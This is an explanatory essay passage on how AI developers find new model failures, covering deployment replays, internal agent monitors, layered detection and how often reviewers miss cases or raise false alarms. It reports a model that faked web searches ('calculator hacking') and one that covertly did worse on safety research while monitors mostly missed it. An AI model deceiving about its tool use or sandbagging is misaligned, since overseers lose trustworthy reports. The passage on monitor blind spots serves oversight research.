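OpenAI has also looked for new failures before a model's release. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* describes a method in which researchers take recent conversations with an older model and have the new model write its own replies. They can then search the replies for unfamiliar behaviour and estimate how common each problem will be.

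The best-known discovery is "calculator hacking". A fault in training rewarded GPT-5.1 for superficial use of its web tool, and the model learned to use the browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. In a passage reposted by the forum user Jayjader, OpenAI calls this a new form of misalignment and says it made up most of GPT-5.1's deceptive behaviour after release. A deception classifier might have registered the increase, but its total would not have shown that most of it came from a single habit.

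The evidence that replays give advance warning is still limited. The researchers tested the method on four releases, but they made predictions without knowing the outcome only for GPT-5.4; the other three analyses were retrospective. The researchers also identify realistic tool use as a central difficulty, because the simulation has to supply a plausible result if the new model searches for something the old one didn't. A replay also can't show how the user would have reacted to the new reply, so the method is poorly suited to harms that develop over weeks of conversation.

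Sometimes users notice a change first, and developers can then use logs to help explain it. Users noticed, for example, that GPT-5.1 mentioned goblins unusually often. Clauday's *OpenAI's goblin postmortem* reports that ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality setting produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions, which made them about 78 times as frequent per response as under all other settings combined. It would not have been reasonable to include a category for goblin mentions in advance, but because the logs recorded the personality setting, staff could trace the habit to a training reward that favoured playful comparisons with creatures.

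### Monitoring agents inside OpenAI

AI agents leave longer records than chatbots because they run commands and edit files as well as write answers. AINews' *OpenAI Uses GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents, Revealing Misalignment Risks* describes a system that OpenAI had introduced by March 2026 to monitor its internal agents. The system reviewed tens of millions of logs, each within 30 minutes.

OpenAI's monitor flagged everything that employees had reported independently, and other cases too. A commenter on *How we monitor internal coding agents* objected that employees' reports are a low bar. They are an especially weak test for novel failures, because employees and the monitor could easily miss the same unfamiliar behaviour. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, OpenAI acknowledged that it could not yet confidently measure how many cases the monitor missed in open-ended traffic.

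*How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes OpenAI's detection system, which had four automated layers by October 2026. The first is a set of activation probes, which look for telltale patterns in a model's internal calculations. A reviewing model, an investigative agent and an automated investigation follow, and people handle the response. OpenAI tests the system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, and also audits current internal traffic. The audits matter most for novel failures, because somebody has already recognised every recorded incident.

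Even several layers of monitoring can miss a kind of behaviour almost entirely. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that a model had done worse work on some safety research without disclosing it, and that the company's monitors mostly missed this.

OpenAI also publishes some findings as individual accounts. *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, from September 2026, came with six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour from the previous six months. A detailed account lets other developers search their own logs for similar behaviour, even if nobody has agreed on a category for it.

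### False alarms and reviewers' time

Serious failures are rare, so even an accurate reviewer raises mostly false alarms. In a hypothetical example, 1,000 of a million conversations contain a failure. A first reviewer catches 80% of the failures and wrongly flags 5% of the other conversations. Two further reviewers each keep 90% of the real failures they receive and 5% of the false alarms.

| Stage | Real failures | False alarms | Share of flags that are real |
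|---|---|---|---|
| After the first reviewer | 800 | 49,950 | 1.6% |
| After the second | 720 | 2,498 | 22% |
| After the third | 648 | 125 | 84% |

At five minutes per flag, a person would need more than two years of full-time work to read all the first reviewer's flags, but only about 64 hours to read the third's. Software could also save time by sorting the first reviewer's flags into 200 groups, since a person could read five examples from each in about 83 hours. This would work well if false alarms resembled each other, because the reader could then dismiss whole groups.

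Later layers can't recover cases that the first one misses. The first reviewer might miss 90% of the 1,000 cases of an unfamiliar failure and pass on 100, of which about 81 would remain after the other two layers. That could still be enough, because 81 similar cases would probably form a noticeable group. A high miss rate is therefore tolerable in open-ended review for failures that recur often, but not for a single disastrous action, such as an agent's intrusion into another company's systems.

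The number of missed cases is also hard to estimate. In the example, the first reviewer leaves 200 failures among 949,250 unflagged conversations. A person who read 3,000 of those conversations at random would find none of the failures about 53% of the time. After finding none, the true rate could still be one in 1,000, or around 950 missed failures. Random reading is still worthwhile because it doesn't depend on what the software flags.

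### Privacy and old logs

In open-ended review, software and sometimes people examine conversations that users may consider private. Clio is designed to limit this intrusion at several stages. According to *CLIOPATRA*, the first language model leaves out personal details, and another grades the summary of each group of conversations for privacy from 1 to 5. Researchers are now testing whether such protections work. *CLIOPATRA* covers ways to extract private information from Clio's output, and *CanaryBench* (2026) is a stress test for leaks in summaries of grouped conversations.

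A sensible arrangement is for developers to review a sample of conversations without preset categories, define any new behaviour they find, and then train a classifier to count that behaviour in all traffic. But if they have deleted old conversations to protect users' privacy, the classifier can't count earlier cases in them.

Developers could compromise by keeping short descriptions instead of full conversations, but they would then have to decide in advance how much detail to record. A description of the user's task would show that someone wanted help with an essay, but not that the chatbot had promised to finish it overnight, unless somebody had thought to ask for that detail.
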